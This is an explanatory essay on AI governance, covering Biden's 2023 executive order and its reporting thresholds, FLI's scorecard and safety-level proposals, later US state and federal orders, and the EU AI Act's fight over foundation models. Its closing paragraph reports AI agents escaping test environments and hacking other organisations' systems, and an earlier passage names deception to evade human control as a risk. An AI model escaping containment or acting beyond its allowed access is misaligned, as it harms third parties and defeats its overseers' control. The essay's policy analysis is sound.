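The order's reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

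Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce was to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report on three matters:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm

The Commerce Department would decide which models the rules covered. Until it did, they applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The EU later chose a general threshold of 10²⁵, ten times lower than the US one. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

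Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would reach the model threshold in under twelve days at full speed. A company could therefore train a reportable model over several months on a cluster too small to report.

Biden could require these reports without Congress under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that the extent of those powers depends on how "national defense" is defined. The order tied the reports to national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. A separate emergency-powers law supported planned rules that would require cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models.

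The order gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or a release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted at the time that companies had to disclose what they did, but that their actions could still be inadequate. Before official testing guidance existed, companies had to share the results of any relevant tests they had conducted, which is weaker than a duty to test.

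### The scorecard

FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), prepared for the Bletchley summit, already contained a fuller assessment of the order, but the October issue did not mention it.

The scorecard marks 17 proposals, including laws, company policies, open letters and manifestos, with a tick or a cross in each of 12 columns. Biden's order gets six ticks. China's AI rules get seven and a compromise text of the EU AI Act gets eight, while Britain's guidance for companies and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy get five each. The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who spoke at the same forum as Tegmark, gets one tick because it does not call for AI to replace humanity.

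The totals mean little, since the columns have equal weight and several ticks reward a proposal merely for not exempting somebody. The six columns on binding requirements are more useful. There the order gets a single tick, for registration, and its text mostly bears FLI out:

| Column | FLI's mark | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tick | Developers had to report training plans and security measures |
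| Third-party audits | Cross | Developers reported test results, but no independent body had to examine the model |
| Burden of proof | Cross | Nobody had to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it |
| Risk bounds | Cross | It set no maximum acceptable probability of harm |
| Liability | Cross | It promised to enforce existing consumer law but created no new liability for developers |
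| Compute limits | Cross | 10²⁶ operations triggered a report and did not cap training |

FLI also gave the order a tick for not exempting military AI, which looks generous because the order's instruction to write red-teaming guidelines excludes AI used as a component of a national security system. The crosses for liability and burden of proof are accurate, but they probably reflect the limits of presidential power as much as those of Biden's ambition, since a general licensing or liability regime would have needed an act of Congress.

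### FLI's Safety Standards Policy

In the same document, FLI proposed its own rules, borrowing the idea of four AI safety levels from Anthropic. Anthropic's policy let the company decide when it was safe to continue, and FLI replaced that discretion with legal requirements. A model is placed in a level if it meets either the computing power trigger or the capability trigger.

| Level | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
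|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Early but unreliable signs of dangerous abilities | Register with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | A national authority approves the safety plan | National authorities approve the developer's numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
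| 4 | 10²⁷ FLOP, or the potential to enable AGI | An international agency approves the safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

The thresholds provide a rough version of the test that Tegmark's statement lacked. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Biden's order called for a report, while FLI would have required approval. FLI gave its own policy a cross for compute limits because its threshold, like the order's, triggers a requirement rather than capping compute. FLI wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not yet meet the standards.

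Level 3 takes its method from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers calculate the probability of an accident using long records of how parts fail. A new kind of AI model has no such record, and the calculation must also allow for people who deliberately try to misuse it.

Level 4 is far harder. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Engineers have done this for conventional software, where they can define exactly what the program should do. FLI wanted proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, robustness to malicious use and "alignment with human values". Somebody might write a precise specification for parts of the first three. But nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of human values, and a proof based on a poor definition would not show that a model is aligned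 with them. The model is also hard to verify because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

Tegmark was working on this himself, and had just written a paper on provably safe AGI with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whom FLI interviewed on its podcast that October. In 2023, though, the requirement would have effectively banned level 4 systems until research caught up. FLI also wanted the UN Security Council to approve each level 4 system until the international agency existed. This would have made the requirement even stricter, since Russia or China could have vetoed an American model and the United States could have vetoed a Chinese one.

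### From the Senate roadmap to the order of 2026

The four senators in the Working Group published their roadmap in May 2024. It calls for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. On safety, it mostly asks committees to consider rules that depend on what a model can do, and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. It urges companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. It leaves open whether new liability rules are needed and does not propose licensing.

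The Senate roadmap clearly supports only one of Tegmark's five recommendations, research funding. He still applauded the senators in his *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) and was pleased that they had recognised the risks of AGI. He complained that the United States was far behind Europe and asked for "commonsense regulation", but did not mention that the roadmap left out licensing.

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He could do so on his own because Biden had acted without Congress. Trump then ordered a plan to promote AI, and in December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The December order, *Ensuring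 a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

States legislated anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois went furthest with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

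FLI had asked for audits and incident reporting in 2023, so the states have given it part of what it wanted. None of the three laws requires developers to get a licence. FLI's *Policy and Research* page lists a statement from 3 October 2025 celebrating "breakthrough AI safety legislation", which probably refers to SB 53, since California's governor had signed it four days earlier.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington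 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also seeks to get defensive tools to community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. Ng had warned the Senate about almost exactly this risk in 2023, giving the example of a hostile state using AI against a regional bank.

Biden's order required companies to send reports, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself. Trump's order is also based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it, which answers one of Ng's objections. But Section 3(c) rules out FLI's main demand by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026) says this clause "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, an idea Tegmark had promoted three years earlier.

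Supporters of light regulation were only partly reassured. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), feared that a voluntary review could become a de facto requirement that favours established companies. His fear had some basis, since the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The Service also sees the opposite danger, that a developer can decline to take part.

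Aguirre responded the next day in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). He called the order "an important step in the right direction", much as FLI had greeted Biden's, and added that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He asked for a mandatory review of the most powerful systems before deployment, with the government able to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. His proposal was narrower than what FLI sought in 2023. It would leave the government to find the danger, and would not require developers to prove that their models are safe or that the benefits outweigh the risks.

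## What was the fight over foundation models in the EU AI Act, and was the newsletter's account of it right?

In late 2023 the EU institutions fought over whether the AI Act should put duties on the makers of foundation models or only on companies that use AI for risky purposes. FLI's newsletter described the dispute and what it meant for smaller firms fairly well. It was less reliable on causes, blaming American lobbying first for a reversal that French and German companies probably had more to do with. It also quoted a poll figure on a different question.

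### How the Act came to cover models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, regulate high-risk ones such as employment and law enforcement, and place few requirements on most others. It had no provisions for models that can do many things. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of the talks, the Council first wanted to cover general-purpose AI only when somebody used it for a regulated purpose. By late 2022 it wanted some of the duties for high-risk systems to apply to general-purpose systems too.

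In June 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament adopted a text with a new Article 28b, which placed duties on every maker of a foundation model, regardless of how customers used the model. Makers would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that their output came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

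The autumn trilogues moved towards tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

| Date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October | Negotiators moved towards a tiered approach |
| 5 November | Spain, which chaired the Council, presented a draft: documentation and copyright duties for all models; registration, risk assessment and audits for the top tier |
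| 9 November | France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a technical meeting, and Parliament's side left about two hours early |
| About 18 November | The three governments circulated a joint paper |
| 19 November | The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties |
| 21 November | Negotiators discussed the compromise, which became the new basis for talks |
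| 6–7 December | Negotiators settled the model rules in a 22-hour session |
| 8 December | They reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight |

Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of Parliament, described the breakdown in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. He would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing as he left the room, but within a week he was back to 50%.

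France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the law with the support of one more government. Under EU voting rules, four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a measure in the Council, and these three represent nearly half. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that binding rules were not expected to win a qualified majority, and that the three governments' proposal had met with rejection in Parliament.

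That proposal was Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It offered "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, which lists details such as a model's size, intended use, limitations and test results. A public body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU might add some later if developers repeatedly broke the codes' transparency requirements without correcting the problem. The three governments also rejected a two-tier approach.

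FLI's campaign page, *Protect the EU AI Act*, said this would exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". That was an overstatement, since developers would have had to publish the cards. But the cards would have followed the developers' own best practices, with no penalty for a bad one, so FLI had reason to be alarmed.

### The case for regulating uses

The joint paper argued that the risk lies in what people do with AI rather than in the technology itself. Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C (quoted in Willison 2023). People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks without regulating the language. Andrew Ng made the same point to the US Senate a few weeks later, using an electric motor as his example.

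The comparison works for many harms, such as bias in a recruitment tool, where the setting matters more than the model. It works less well when the dangerous ability is already in the model. A programmer must already know how to write malware to write it in C, whereas a capable model may supply that knowledge. A flaw in the model can also appear in every product built on it.

The governments' other argument was economic. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding in 2023, but had only about eighteen staff. A company that small would feel the cost of compliance far more than Google. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral from its founding, wrote that the duties Parliament proposed would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability.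 *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports part of this, arguing that applying every duty in full to every developer might entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

But Bruegel proposed lighter duties for models that are not systemically important, which is close to the tiered approach the three governments rejected. By one estimate, the strictest tier would have covered about ten providers, most of them not European. So the governments rejected a design that would have burdened their companies' largest rivals most. Their decision makes sense if Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha expected to reach the top tier soon, or feared that the EU would widen it.

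The governments had a better point about timing. In their paper, they objected to writing untested norms into law, and in 2023 there was no settled way to measure whether a model was dangerous. A code is also easier to revise than a statute. But their plan was weak because it included nothing enforceable in the meantime.

### The case for regulating developers

Before the breakdown, the Future of Life Institute (2023) had argued in its recommendations for the trilogues that self-policing would not protect Europeans. It also warned of a loophole that would let a developer escape its duties by declaring that nobody should use its system for a high-risk purpose.

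Its main economic argument was that if the Act regulated only uses, smaller firms that build products on other companies' models would have to prove those products were safe without being able to examine the models. Supporters of regulating uses replied that firms required to meet safety standards would buy only from developers who gave them enough information and guarantees, which would press developers to provide both.

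FLI tested this reply in October with *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), a study in which Alexandra Tsalidis read the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality or accuracy, and refused liability for most kinds of damages. According to the study's text, all five also capped what they would pay at $200 or the price of the service, but its table marks the cap for only four.

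Some terms moved liability in the other direction. Anthropic's went furthest, requiring businesses that accessed its models through an API to indemnify the company against essentially any claim connected with that access, even if they had followed the terms.

The study shows that developers were not volunteering assurances in 2023, but not what they would have offered once the Act applied and thousands of European customers needed the same documents. "As is" clauses are also common in ordinary software contracts. Still, FLI's prediction that small firms would lack the power to renegotiate seems sound for a market with a few large sellers. The newsletter's short account of the study was accurate.

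### Testing the November campaign

The November issue linked to FLI's campaign page, a table comparing the main proposals for the Act, and an op-ed in which Risto Uuk and Jaan Tallinn argued that leaving foundation models unregulated would hurt start-ups. The issue itself made three claims that can be checked against other sources.

FLI wrote that the three governments' position "reflects two years of intense lobbying by major American tech companies", and then mentioned lobbying by German and French AI firms as well. American companies certainly lobbied heavily. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with researchers. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings,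 185 of them with industry.

But these figures concern the Commission and Parliament, which both kept defending binding rules. The evidence about national governments is thinner. Google and Microsoft sent them position papers, and Meta sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In mid-October Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, and a month later France, Germany and Italy rejected it in their joint paper. That position conflicted with Microsoft's request for rules that covered only the most capable models.

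The link to European companies is more direct. Taylor Wessing attributes the reversal to pressure from domestic AI firms, naming Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and the IAPP article reports that France and Germany argued on behalf of companies such as Mistral. FLI's own campaign page said the proposal was "presumably to protect" those two firms, but its newsletter had a different emphasis.

Like FLI, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the turnaround to Big Tech's lobbying, although the group's longer report had described support from European governments as somewhat unexpected. The two camps also overlapped. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt had invested in Mistral, and its founders had worked at Meta and Google. American companies may well have spread the argument about regulating uses, which Microsoft had put to the Commission in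 March, but none of this shows that they caused the French, German and Italian governments to change their positions.

FLI was lobbying too. It had opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, as discussion of the Commission's proposal began, and had a team of three. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report, FLI influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts, and Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Zenner called FLI's staff pragmatic, with legal and technical expertise, but sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". In its May 2023 newsletter, FLI had welcomed Parliament's draft as consistent with its own 2021 position paper.

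FLI disclosed this work, though the November issue used the word "lobbying" only for the other side. The May issue included FLI's number in the EU's register of lobbyists, and the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that FLI has been in the German register since January 2022. FLI also runs a widely read reference website on the Act, and the site's *About us* page identifies FLI as the owner.

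FLI wrote that the three governments' position opposed that of "over 80% of the European public polled". The figure comes from Control AI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), which reports a YouGov survey done for Control AI. Like FLI, Control AI was campaigning against the exemption. YouGov questioned 4,393 adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 21 and 28 November. In each country, over 80% thought the Act should hold model makers wholly or partly responsible for harm their models cause.

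That is a question about who pays after something goes wrong. The joint paper covered developers' duties beforehand, not liability for harm. A respondent could consistently want Mistral to pay damages and prefer codes of conduct to Article 28b. Another result in the same survey fits FLI's point much better. Over two thirds of respondents in each of the four countries agreed that the Act should make developers prove their foundation models safe. FLI could have used this lower figure and been right about the direction of public opinion, at least in those countries.

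FLI cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, as an opponent of the three governments, which is partly right. In Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), the Alliance warned that self-regulation would shift compliance to small firms, and asked for third-party assessments of large models. FLI made the same argument. The Alliance's request was stricter than the final law.

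The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* welcomed deregulation for foundation models from start-ups and medium-sized companies. The Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, said that models should be regulated "if they dominate the market" and that the law should otherwise cover only applications. The Alliance suggested identifying dominant models by their computing power and their numbers of end users and business users. Its position on small developers was closer to that of the three governments than to Parliament's June text.

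European businesses were divided, as the 150-company letter had already shown. The newsletter listed "European businesses" among the opponents of the exemption without mentioning those that supported it.

### Did pushback produce the deal?

FLI told subscribers in December that a deal with rules for foundation models came "following pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations, and many others". FLI claimed only that the deal came after the pushback, but most readers would infer that the pushback caused it. Control AI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* goes further and lists defeating the exemption among its own achievements.

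Amnesty International criticised the three governments, and AI experts objected in a letter to the German government on 28 November. Such pressure may have made it harder for Germany to maintain its position. But the Commission had proposed a compromise with binding duties on 19 November, before that letter and more than two weeks before FLI's November issue. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the approach negotiators adopted as close to the Commission's proposal. Negotiators kept codes of conduct, but as a supplement to the rules.

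The outcome can also be explained without a campaign. Parliament had to approve the law and had already walked out once, and everybody wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. There may also have been a trade. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had told IAPP that foundation models, police use of biometric identification and enforcement were interlinked and had to be solved in parallel. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed in the final deal, while the Council had the upper hand on security and won exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. No published record shows that one was traded for the other, but a trade is at least as plausible as the newsletter's account, which left out the Council's gains.

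### What the final rules require

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its announcement of the deal, sets out two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
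- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency

Open-source models are exempt from most of the basic duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act requires no licence before training or release, so FLI got less than it had asked for elsewhere. Parliament's list also omits the independent auditors that negotiators had considered for the top tier in October.

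The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

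6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁵

This is above the EU's threshold and well below the 10²⁶ at which Biden's order required a report. Ten thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier would finish the run in about 58 days. If the developer cut the training data to 3 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁴ and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply, though the model might be only slightly less capable. The threshold is therefore a starting point. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

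### From the deal to enforcement

Before the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission organised a code of practice to show developers how to comply. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and research worked on the code from September 2024, and alleges that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access towards the end. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that politicians who had shaped the Act feared the EU would yield to those companies and to the Trump administration. FLI's 2023 diagnosis fits this later episode better than it fits the 2023 fight over foundation models.

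The next pressure came from the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package to loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl traced many of the package's proposals to large technology companies, in an analysis that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) posted in January. FLI's *Trilogue Breakdown*, an issue of its separate newsletter on the Act, reports that one round of talks in spring 2026 ended without agreement on postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, a key part of the Act, until December 2027. The talks failed mainly over the requirements for machinery and medical devices.

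On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

Its first large cases may come soon. Reuters (4 December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). A law that regulated only uses would have been even harder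 to apply, because the models did the damage during testing, before any customer had used them.
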